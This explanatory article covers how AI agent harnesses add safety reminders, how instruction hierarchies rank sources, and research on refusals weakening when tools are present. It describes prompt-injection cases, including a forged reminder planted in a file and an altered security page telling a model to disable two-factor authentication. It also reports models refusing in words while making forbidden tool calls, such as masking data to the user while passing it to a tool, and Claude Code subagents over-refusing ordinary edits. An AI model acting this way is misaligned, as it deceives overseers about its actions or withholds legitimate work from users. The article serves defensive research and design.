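# Safety reminders and trained refusals in AI agents: how reliably each works

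## What safety reminders and trained refusals are

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A coding agent, for example, can open files, edit them and run tests without anyone checking each step. Some people ask agents to do harmful work, and harmful work can also come up partway through a task that began innocently.

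Trained refusals and safety reminders are defences that act on the model's own behaviour. In a trained refusal, the model declines a harmful request because of what it learned in training, without needing an instruction to do so. A safety reminder is a short protective message that the software around the model adds to the model's input during a run, often right after a tool returns its result. Neither can block an action itself, so if the model doesn't refuse or follow the reminder, the task continues unless something else, such as a permission check on the tool, stops it.

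### The agent loop

The model itself runs nothing. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes it, the model only emits a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, does the rest:

1. The harness sends the model a request containing the system prompt (standing instructions from the company that deploys the model), a list of available tools and the user's message.
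2. The model produces an output, which is either an answer for the user or a tool call.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the tool result to everything that came before and sends the whole text back to the model.
5. The model produces its next output, and the cycle repeats until an output contains no tool call.

The fourth step makes reminders possible. Within a run, the model works from its context, which is all the text available to it when it produces an output, and the harness assembles that context afresh each time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's coding agent, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The harness can add a reminder at each of those calls.

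In a harmless task, a user might ask a coding agent to improve the error handling in a short script that downloads exchange rates from a bank's server. The model's first output is a call to the file-reading tool. The harness returns the script, which makes a network call but doesn't handle a failed download. The second output is an edit that catches the failure and retries three times. The harness saves the change and reports success. The third output is a command to run the tests, which pass, and the fourth tells the user what changed. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a run of about the same length, in which an agent repairs three failing tests in four rounds.

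### Where protective text can enter

The harness could have put protective text into that run at several points. The earliest is the system prompt. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat apps in *System Prompts*, and the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 prohibits any work on malicious code, even if the person seems to have a good reason. The system prompt applies to the whole conversation, but by the time the agent edits the script, the user's request and the file's contents come between the rule and the edit. In a long run, there is much more text between them.

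The harness can also append a line to the user's message before the model reads it. Anthropic's chat apps do this to restate the model's instructions in long conversations. Vectara's *Reminders*, which documents a similar feature on a commercial platform for building agents, says that, as a side effect, the added line looks to the model like something the user wrote.

A reminder can also go in the tool result. In the example, a protective line would follow the last line of the script, just before the model decides what to do with it. ConnectOnion's *system_reminder*, the manual for a small plugin, shows a suggestion to run the tests added after the message that a file has been written, with a note to ignore it if it does not apply. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has attached a warning about malware to the files it reads in the same way. Its users can add their own text through hooks,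 small programs that run at set points such as the end of a tool call. A hook can also block a tool call outright, and unlike a reminder, a block works however the model responds.

Finally, the harness can add a separate message after the tool result. Anthropic made this option available to developers on May 28, 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8. The message carries the authority of the company running the agent, which matters because models rank instructions partly by who appears to have sent them.

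Users rarely see safety reminders. Anthropic inserts hook text without showing it as a chat message, but saves it in the session transcript. Vectara adds the reminder only to the model's copy and leaves the original message and tool output unchanged in its event log. A user whose agent suddenly declines an ordinary task may therefore have trouble finding the reminder that caused the refusal.

Vendors give two reasons for adding text late in a run instead of putting the same rule in the system prompt from the start. The first is that models lose track of early instructions. Vectara, which sells a remedy, writes that an instruction from the first turn is effectively invisible by the fortieth. That is a rule of thumb, and the real rate of decay depends on the model and the task. The second reason is cost. Providers store the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charge less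 to reuse it. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that if even one sentence is added to the system prompt during a run, everything cached after it needs processing again. A message added at the end leaves the stored part intact.

### Fixed and conditional reminders

A fixed reminder appears after every event of a certain kind, such as a file read or a user message, whatever the event contains. Many harnesses let the developer make these reminders less frequent. For crucial rules in long sessions, Vectara suggests skipping the first four to eight events, then showing the reminder once every three to five events. Its counters restart after compaction, when the harness replaces old context with a summary, so the initial events are skipped again.

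Thinning is especially risky for safety text. In Pydantic's *System Reminders*, the manual for a similar feature in an open-source toolkit, a reminder set to fire on every third request is by default present only for that request. The model could make a harmful tool call on either of the two requests in between, when it does not see the reminder. Pydantic therefore advises developers to put any rule that must hold at every step in the standing instructions.

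A conditional reminder appears only when a condition is met. The condition can be a simple step count, as in Pydantic's example, which adds a message to wrap up once a run passes twenty steps. Another AI model can also check whether the condition is met. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, which are versions of Claude that check for particular kinds of misuse during the main conversation. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the system can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the response. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the response altogether. The Opus 4.7 prompt lists six reminders and warnings that the model might receive because a classifier fired or another condition was met, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a long-conversation reminder.

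The choice between the two designs depends on whether the model or a detector should judge if the risk is present. A fixed reminder needs no detector, so a detector error can't keep it out of a dangerous case. But it also appears in thousands of harmless cases, and it has to be worded as a condition ("if this file is harmful, then..."), which leaves the judgement to the model. A conditional reminder appears only when a detector judges that the risk is present. If the detector misses a dangerous case, the model gets no reminder. If it raises a false alarm, the model reads a warning about a user who has done nothing wrong, and may treat the warning as evidence against them.

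### How training produces refusals

Refusal training starts with a model that has learned to continue almost every kind of text, including malicious code. Developers train it on examples, such as a request for ransomware followed by a short refusal, or a question about how ransomware spreads followed by an answer. Each example shifts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the demonstrated response more likely.

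In the next stage, the model writes several answers to a request, and a second network, called a reward model, scores them. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model becomes more likely to refuse malware requests if refusing scores higher than complying, and less likely to refuse innocent requests if those refusals score badly. Developers need to train for both, because a model that learned only to refuse harmful requests would also decline a lot of ordinary work.

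Anthropic describes its own procedure only in outline. Its safeguards staff discuss with the training teams which behaviours Claude should and should not show, and harmful outputs found in testing can lead to changes in the reward models. Outside specialists also contribute, including ThroughLine, which works in online crisis support. It helped with conversations about self-harm, where Anthropic wanted a more careful response than a flat refusal.

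Refusal training gives a model a tendency to decline certain requests. Nobody can find a written rule about malware, for example, in the model's weights. The probability that the model declines a request depends on how the request is presented and how closely it resembles the training data.

Trained refusals are part of the model, so they are present wherever it is used. Anthropic's changes to the system prompts of its chat apps do not apply to the programming interface through which other companies build on Claude, so a company that builds its own agent there gets the trained refusals but none of the chat apps' written rules. The same holds within a single run when an agent starts a subagent, which usually begins with a fresh context. A subagent that runs on the same model has the same trained refusals, but it receives a reminder from the parent's context only if the harness adds the text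 again.

### Who can change each one, and at what cost

Anthropic says it can address harmful outputs found in testing by updating the reward models during training or by adjusting the system prompts of models already in use. Adjusting a prompt is much faster. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found from the published prompts that Anthropic had revised the one for Claude Opus 4 twice without releasing a new version of the model. Anthropic also added a long section against reproducing lyrics to the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company, and Willison doubts this was a coincidence. A reminder is also text, so a developer can rewrite it in an afternoon, while changing a trained refusal means producing new weights, testing them and moving users over.

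Only the developer can change a closed model's weights, but a reminder can come from the developer, a company building on the model or an individual user with a hook. A reminder that a user wrote and can delete protects that user from the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect other people from the user. In Claude Code, an organisation's administrators can partly address this by installing hooks that ordinary users cannot switch off.

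A trained refusal adds no text to the context, so almost all of its cost comes from training. A reminder adds tokens, the words and word fragments by which providers charge, every time it fires. Suppose a 60-token reminder follows each of 50 file reads, with one read per request, and stays in the history. The context ends up with 3,000 tokens of reminders. But the harness resends the history with each request, so the model processes the first reminder 50 times, the second 49 times, and so on, for a total of 60 × (50 × 51) / 2 = 76,500 tokens. Caching makes most of those tokens cheap. Anthropic also offers messages that disappear from the model's view once the next tool result or user message arrives. With those, the model processes each reminder only once, for a total of 3,000 tokens.

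Reminders use tokens, but they can set precise rules. One of Vectara's sample reminders forbids the agent to share any document marked internal without a note of approval from a manager. Retraining a general-purpose model for one company's rule would make little sense. Training deals with broad categories such as malware and fraud, and the tendency a model learns can extend to harmful requests that nobody foresaw, whereas people can write reminders only about risks they have thought of.

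Safety reminders and trained refusals are also not fully independent, because both depend on training. A model heeds a reminder only because it learned to follow instructions during training, where it also learned when to distrust them.

### Ignored, or obeyed too literally

In the earlier exchange-rate script example, the harness might add the line "Do not add code that sends data to outside servers." after every file read. This reminder can fail in two ways.

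The agent can ignore the reminder and write an error handler that uploads every crash report, including account details, to a public logging service. It can also obey the reminder too literally and refuse to add the retries, because each retry sends a request to the bank's server, which is an outside server. But the script already contacts that server, the user wants it to, and whoever wrote the reminder never meant to forbid it. This second failure is an example of over-refusal, which means declining a request that the agent should have carried out.

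If vendors are right that instructions fade with distance, that explains why agents ignore some reminders. Agents also ignore reminders that they mistake for prompt injection, in which a third party hides an instruction in a web page or file that the agent will read. Developers train models to resist these hidden instructions, and a genuine reminder beside a tool result can look just like one. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may treat a system message directly after a tool result as text from an untrusted source and disregard it, though it still tells developers to send reminders in that position. For hooks in Claude Code, Anthropic recommends plain statements of fact, such as which server is the live one, because text that reads like a system command can trigger the model's defences against injection. This advice is hard to apply to safety text, because most of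 it consists of commands.

Models obey instructions literally partly because developers want them to follow instructions precisely. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to do this more than earlier ones did, and told customers to be explicit about what they wanted. Such a model will also follow a carelessly worded instruction to the letter. A safety reminder of one or two sentences has little room for exceptions, and a reminder with fixed wording will eventually appear in situations that call for one.

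Rewording the reminder can fix one failure but cause the other. A phrase like ConnectOnion's "ignore if not applicable" would let the agent add its retries, but would also give it a reason to dismiss the warning when it applies. Anthropic similarly instructs Claude, in its chat prompt, to follow the long-conversation reminder if it is relevant and otherwise disregard it. Firmer wording removes that reason, but it makes the reminder sound more like an injected command and leaves the model less room to make an exception for a harmless retry.

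## How a model decides whether a reminder has authority

A reminder attached to a tool result appears in the same place as text from third parties, and models are trained not to follow instructions in that text. Suppose an agent opens a file, and the last line of the tool's output tells it to refuse all edits if the code is malicious. The harness may have added that line, or the file's author may have written it. The model should follow the line only if it came from the harness, but the wording can be identical in both cases.

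### The published rules

OpenAI's answer is a ranking of sources, which it calls the chain of command. The ranking in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, has six levels:

1. Root: rules in the document itself that no message can override.
2. System: rules and messages that only OpenAI can supply.
3. Developer: instructions from the company that builds on the model.
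4. User: requests from the person using the product.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.
6. No authority: tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

The model ignores an instruction if it conflicts with a higher-level one, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if it looks like a mistake. It treats instructions in a tool result only as information. A safety reminder therefore has authority when it appears in a developer message, but not when the same sentence appears at the end of a file returned by a tool.

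A higher level can delegate all or part of its authority to a lower one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant to use a customer's pasted preferences for style but not for substance. The preferences include a thank-you line and free shipping on demand, and the correct reply includes the thank-you line but refuses the free shipping. A harness could do the same for reminders, with standing instructions that notices may appear after tool results and that the model should obey them only when they call for more caution.

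Users can also give authority implicitly. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's own instruction files. In such cases, OpenAI tells the model to follow embedded instructions that are clearly intended and low-risk, and to ask first if they might be intended but could have serious side effects. An instruction file in the working folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

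OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists an update to the chain of command among the changes, but Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

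Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists Anthropic, the operators who build on its models and the end users as the parties whose instructions count. Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information. It should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and examine requests to unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be careful.

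Anthropic applies the same idea to automated reminders in its published prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. It tells Claude that Anthropic will never send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions or asks Claude to act against its values. It also warns that users can add text in tags to the end of their own messages and claim it is from Anthropic. In the third-party comparison *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, jsynowiec found that this section had not changed since Anthropic introduced it.

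If a message claims to be an Anthropic reminder but loosens the rules, Claude can reject it as fake without working out who wrote it, because genuine reminders never loosen them. This test doesn't help with forged messages that tighten the rules, because genuine reminders do that too. Claude also receives this test only in Anthropic's chat apps.

### How developers train the ranking

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the ranking in 2024, called it the "instruction hierarchy" and trained a model to follow it. Their version had three levels: system, user and tool. If the system message prohibits revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. OpenAI later added the developer level between system and user.

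Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a newer training set from OpenAI, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response lies in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Each role can narrow the options that the roles above it have left open. If a role's instruction would leave no options, the model ignores it.

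Under this rule, the model always discards a safety reminder in a tool result if it contradicts the user, which is when a reminder is most needed. Suppose a user asks an agent to improve a script that turns out to be spyware, and the system prompt does not mention malware. The model can follow the user's request only by improving the script, but the reminder permits only refusals. No response satisfies both, so the model discards the reminder.

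The reminder can still take precedence if it arrives at a higher level or if a higher level has given it authority. It can also help without authority. If the model has been trained to refuse to build spyware, a reminder of what the script does may be enough to trigger that refusal. The model then uses the reminder as information, which the rules for tool results allow.

Guo and colleagues train a model to follow the ranking by having a second model attack it. The attacker, which has no safety guardrails, is given a high-priority rule, such as "output valid JSON" or "never reveal this PIN", and writes a lower-priority message meant to make the model in training break the rule. It tests the message on the current version of that model and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then produces several responses to the final message. A short program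 scores each response, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The tasks are deliberately easy, so a low score should mean that the model followed the wrong instruction, not that the task was too hard.

A model could do well in this contest by refusing whenever the word "password" appears. To prevent that, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that an attacker had rewritten to look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. In one of these requests, the higher-priority message contains the password and a note that it is not confidential.

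The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the ranking from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, the score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. When the system prompt included a safety policy, the training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model also improved against attacks that insert a fake system message and claim its authority. Its score on an outside test for needless refusals barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90. However, its win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and it did not improve on conflicts between system and developer messages.

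The effect of such training on a reminder depends on where the reminder appears. A rule in the system prompt becomes harder to override, but a genuine reminder inside a tool result looks like the attacks the model has learned to resist, so the model may ignore it.

### How often models keep to the ranking

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, is the broadest recent measurement. It ran 32 model configurations five times each through 2,688 scenarios, 2,323 of which contained a conflict. In one group of scenarios, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In the other, the user sets a harmless task and a tool returns text with a conflicting instruction. For some of the second group, simulated environments carry out whatever tool calls the model chooses, whereas an earlier benchmark, IHEval, scripted the calls in advance.

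On average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of the first group and the user's instructions in 69.6% of the second. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular model. A strong score on the first group did not guarantee one on the second. McCauley and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the system prompt that tool results are untrusted. It helped some models, and the size of the benefit depended on how the conflicting text arrived. The warning also gives the model a reason to distrust the harness's own reminders when they appear in tool results, an effect the benchmark does not measure.

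A model can score low on such tests because it follows the wrong instruction or because it is bad at the task. *IH-Benchmark* includes 365 scenarios without a conflict as a check. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses 78,894 test items in six languages and runs tasks both with and without a contradictory lower-priority instruction. The drop in score between the two conditions is the effect of the conflict.

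Some models barely rank one source of instructions above another. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a test of eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user over formatting, wording and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for the rest, the source made no difference. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, usually sided with the user, yet the researchers could predict from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By altering that activity, they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. That result covers only four conflicts, and nobody has shown that the same holds for safety rules.

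*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) presents evidence that models infer who is speaking partly from writing style and from plain statements such as "the following text is from the user", as well as from the markers that the software puts around each message. Anyone can forge the style and the statements.

### A separate channel for the operator

An operator can avoid part of this problem by keeping the reminder out of the tool result. Anthropic now lets developers insert system messages during a run, and the application sets each message's role in a separate field of the request. A web page that contains the words "system message" cannot set that field.

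According to Anthropic's documentation, these system messages take precedence over the user's messages when the two conflict, and a later system message takes precedence over an earlier one, including the original system prompt. A harness can therefore impose or lift a restriction halfway through a run, even against the user's wishes.

The protection works only if the harness keeps outside text out of system messages. If a developer copies part of a web page into one, perhaps to warn the model about it, the page's author can instruct the model with the operator's authority. Anthropic tells developers never to put tool output, retrieved documents or other third-party content in system messages.

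A model doesn't automatically obey a message, even when it is correctly labelled. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, whatever the role of the message they appear in, and says that "ignore what the user said" is less effective than a statement of what has changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may also misjudge a genuine label after a tool result. For these two models, Anthropic advises putting a user's follow-up in the user's own message, never in the same block as a notice from the harness.

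### Tightening and loosening

Many harnesses still put reminders in tool results, so models often have to decide on weak evidence whether a reminder has authority. A model that obeys a forged restriction fails to do some legitimate work, while one that obeys a forged permission may do harm.

A model could need much stronger evidence to obey a message that lifts a restriction than to obey one that imposes it. As a rough illustration, suppose that wrongly stopping a task causes a loss of 1 unit and wrongly doing harm causes a loss of 99, and let p be the probability that a message is genuine. If every genuine restriction is justified, ignoring a message that imposes one has an expected loss of 99p, while obeying it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the model should obey whenever p is above 1%. For a message that lifts a restriction, wrongly obeying causes the loss of 99 and wrongly ignoring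 causes the loss of 1, so the model should obey only when p is above 99%.

This supports Anthropic's practice of examining permissions more closely than restrictions. The argument is strong in a chat app, where text at the end of a user's message comes from either the company or the user. If the user forged a restriction, only that user would be worse off.

Forged reminders in an agent's tool results usually come from a third party, and the user is harmed if the model obeys them. If a model accepts any restriction it reads, anyone who writes a file or web page it opens can block the user's work. For example, a malware author could add a line forbidding AI systems to analyse the file, and a security team's agent would then decline to examine the code it most needed to see.

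A message can also sound cautious while asking for something dangerous. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow a company page on new security procedures, but an attacker has altered the page to tell the model to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The model should stop and ask the user to confirm. It has to judge each requested action by its effect, because an attacker can easily fake the heading "security update".

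The results from *IH-Benchmark* suggest that models already apply something like the double standard. When a tool result contained conflicting text, models were better at protecting private information and refusing unauthorised tool calls than at keeping to the user's task and the required answer format. The task category includes text that tries to induce a refusal or block a necessary step, as well as attempts to change the subject. Its average therefore does not measure resistance to forged refusals alone, but it gives no reason to think that models resist them especially well.

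The calculation was also based on the assumption that a genuine restriction is always justified, which is false for a fixed reminder that follows every file read. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, the average loss from ignoring a genuine malware reminder is 99/10,000, or about 0.01 units. The average loss from refusing every edit is almost 1. Refusing would therefore be wrong even if the model were certain that the reminder was genuine. Some Claude Code subagents made this kind of mistake in 2026 when they put a real malware reminder above the user's request. A high rank doesn't justify a literal reading either. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* tells models to prioritize both the letter and the spirit of higher-ranking instructions.

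A model can often accept a restrictive reminder safely on weak evidence if it treats the reminder as a reason to check rather than an order to stop. It can examine the file for signs of malware, refuse if it finds them, and otherwise finish the edit and tell the user about the reminder. This takes a little time and gives the right result whoever wrote the reminder. Checking works less well when the file alone doesn't show whether the request is harmful, as with a network scanner that a defender and an attacker would write in the same way. The model then needs to know who is asking and what the operator permits, and it can't learn either from a reminder of unknown origin.

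## Why refusals learned in conversation weaken when a model uses tools

Developers train and test refusals mostly on conversations, where the model reads a request and writes an answer. An agent also has to decide whether to call a tool. In 2026, several research groups found that models often carry out harmful requests that they decline in words.

A reminder without authority depends on the trained refusal it triggers, so if tool use weakens that refusal, the reminder also becomes less effective.

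### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: a plain chat message, a message to a model with suitable tools, and a message to a model with tools that added the kind of pressure used in jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The tools included functions for transferring money, retrieving patient records and changing grades. A program flagged a tool call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by entering "skip_approval" where an approval number belonged.

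The main measure is the share of requests refused in chat for which the same model made an unsafe call once it had tools. Rarely refusing in chat doesn't in itself raise or lower a model's score.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Of those, unsafe call with tools and jailbreak pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
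| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The highest figure, 66%, comes from one model under jailbreak pressure. With ordinary wording, the figures ranged from 10% to 52%. Qwen3-14B's refusals in chat were almost useless for predicting its tool calls, since it made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused and on 54% of all harmful requests.

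Command R scored low, calling a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so part of its apparent safety comes from using tools less often in general.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of having tools because the wording also changed. The chat versions didn't mention tools, while the other versions asked for specific ones. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the calls without running them, so the results cover only what the models tried to do on their first move, not any further weakening as tool calls accumulate over a long run.

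### Refusing in words while calling the tool

A model can also refuse a request in writing and still call a tool to act on it in the same turn. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models (3 to 12 billion parameters) a tool for fetching web pages. They made 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. Depending on the model, the agent fetched the page for 8% to 90% of the requests. In 33.6% of those harmful calls, the same turn also contained a written refusal, with the share ranging from zero for Mistral-7B to 47% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

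Fetching a page does little damage by itself, so Nawal and colleagues also judged the answers. Averaged across the models, 74.5% of the answers that followed a fetch were harmful. A model could also answer harmfully without fetching. Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 8% of the harmful requests, but it answered another 60% harmfully from memory.

The models' trained refusals still reduced tool calls for harmful requests, but less strongly than they reduced harmful answers in conversation. When asked only to summarise the same pages, the models fetched them at least 95% of the time. Nawal and colleagues split 147 of the harmful requests into a topic, a requested action and a detail such as "step by step", and tested every combination of keeping or neutralising the three parts. Neutralising the requested action, such as "explain how to produce", changed the rate of calls by 19 percentage points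 on average, while neutralising the topic changed it by 8. The effects had the same order in three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which fetched pages for 21% to 44% of harmful requests and 93% to 99% of harmless ones.

Stronger models show the same contradiction. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model worked as an assistant in regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals, employment and law, with simulated tools that returned sensitive data. Of the 17,420 runs, 13,533 included a forbidden request, usually with a jailbreak. The rest used legitimate requests to check the scoring.

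In this study, a "gap" is a case where the model's final message refused the request but the model had already made a forbidden tool call. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of gaps. When its system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of its 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same prompt. GPT-5.2 also sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message to the user while putting the real social security number or password into the tool call.

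Some gaps are less damning than the name suggests. Because the scoring used the final message, a model that looked up a patient's record, realised what it had found and declined to share it counted the same as one that refused while taking the forbidden action. Still, the lookup itself was forbidden, and on a real system the query would already have run by the time the model declined.

### How far safety wording closes the gap

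Cartagena and Teixeira ran every scenario with three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety prompt added instructions to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain a refusal instead of proceeding. The third prompt told the model to call tools early and often. The table gives the share of forbidden requests for which the model made at least one forbidden call.

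| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety wording | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |

The safety wording reduced forbidden calls in all six models, but by very different amounts. It removed about three quarters of Claude's, three fifths of GPT-5.2's and only a fifth of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's odd improvement under the third prompt came mostly from using fewer tools of every kind.

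Even with the safety wording, 219 of the roughly 4,500 runs in that condition, about 5%, combined a written refusal with a forbidden call. Grok and DeepSeek did this slightly more often than under the neutral prompt, although both made fewer forbidden calls. The combination requires a written refusal, so wording that produces more refusals also creates more chances for one to accompany a call. The rate of forbidden calls is therefore a better guide to safety than the rate of this combination.

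That rate is also hard to interpret, because Claude made no tool call in 74% of the runs under the neutral prompt. When the six models did use a tool, they each avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore attribute most of Claude's lead to avoiding tools. But avoiding the tool is the right response to a forbidden request, so excluding those runs also excludes the successful refusals. The results on legitimate requests don't show whether Claude avoids tools in general, because the scoring checked for forbidden calls, not whether the model finished the work.

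Safety wording had just as uneven an effect on small open models. Gupta and colleagues tested it on requests that the models had refused in chat. It cut the share of these requests that led to unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama. Mistral's share barely changed, from 25% to 23%, and Qwen still made unsafe calls on 39%. When Nawal and colleagues combined a safety warning in the system prompt with a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls, their models still fetched pages for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

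All of this wording was in the system prompt or tool description from the start, rather than in a reminder added after a tool result. The figures therefore show how much protective text can strengthen a refusal in general, but not what a later reminder would add.

### The refusal direction

Some researchers have looked for the cause inside open models. Each layer of a model represents the text read so far as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in this space controls refusal in chat models. Removing it suppressed refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

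To find the direction, researchers record the numbers at one layer for many harmful and harmless requests. They average each group, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length one:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

A new request with internal state h then gets the refusal score s = h · r. Suppose the state had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction r would be (1, 0), and a request with state (4, 7) would score 4, close to the harmful average of 5. The second number would not affect the score because its average is the same for both groups.

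In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues used this score to find out which part of an agent's context weakens refusals. They wrote a slightly altered, harmless version of each of 400 harmful tool-use requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot, but only 3% when the same requests came with an agent's usual instructions and tools.

They then added the parts of the agent's context one at a time. At each step, they measured how often a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. As a chatbot, Llama reached 0.927. Adding a description of the agent's role barely changed this, adding instructions on using tools lowered it to 0.891, and adding the tool descriptions lowered it to 0.740. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, with smaller drops. Llama still reached 0.916 with a chat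 prompt padded to a similar length with harmless text, so length was not the main cause of the drop.

Harnesses usually describe tools in a format called JSON, with nested fields for the name and type of each argument. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions as plain text with the same meaning, Llama's score recovered to 0.885. When they kept the JSON but replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, the score reached only 0.776. The format therefore lowered the score more than the content did. Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use teaches models to treat the format as a cue to act, which is plausible but untested.

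They also tested the effect directly by measuring how JSON shifts Llama's internal state compared with plain text, then subtracting that shift while the model responded. Subtracting it at moderate strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 5% to 47.5% and reduced harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. Doubling the strength made 77.5% of the outputs unusable.

### Why restoring the signal is not enough

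Gupta and colleagues found a weaker refusal score in four of their five models when tools were present. In all five, a low score predicted an unsafe call fairly well, at 0.76 to 0.86 on the same scale. If the weaker score fully explained the unsafe calls, restoring it should have stopped them. To test this, they replaced the score in each tool run with the score from the matching chat.

That reversed 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama-3.1-70B, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. It reversed 90% in Gemma, though Gemma had made few unsafe calls to begin with. In all five models, most reversals came from making no call rather than a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The direction mainly affects whether a model makes a call and has little effect on how safe that call is.

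One reason for the low success rate is that refusal probably does not depend on a single direction. It may be spread over several directions, layers or positions in the text, and the experiment restored only one number at one layer. The direction can also change when tools are present. In Llama-3.1-70B, the average score did not fall, but the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests with tools overlapped little with the chat direction, so restoring the chat score could do little.

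The refusal direction is not always a reliable measure of refusal either. Removing it lowered refusals in Command R, Mistral and Llama, as expected, but raised them in Qwen and Gemma. Nawal and colleagues saw a similar split when they strengthened a refusal direction in the models they tested. Harmful calls fell by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B but rose by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B.

In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the refusal signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe tool calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones, which would make the agent close to useless. Using a low refusal score to trigger another safeguard may be more useful than adjusting the score.

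All this internal evidence comes from open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, because outside researchers cannot read the internal states of closed ones. *Mind the GAP* shows that stronger models also refuse in words and act anyway, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same. The findings already differ between open models, which is a good reason not to assume that it is.

### When the agent has already stated the rule

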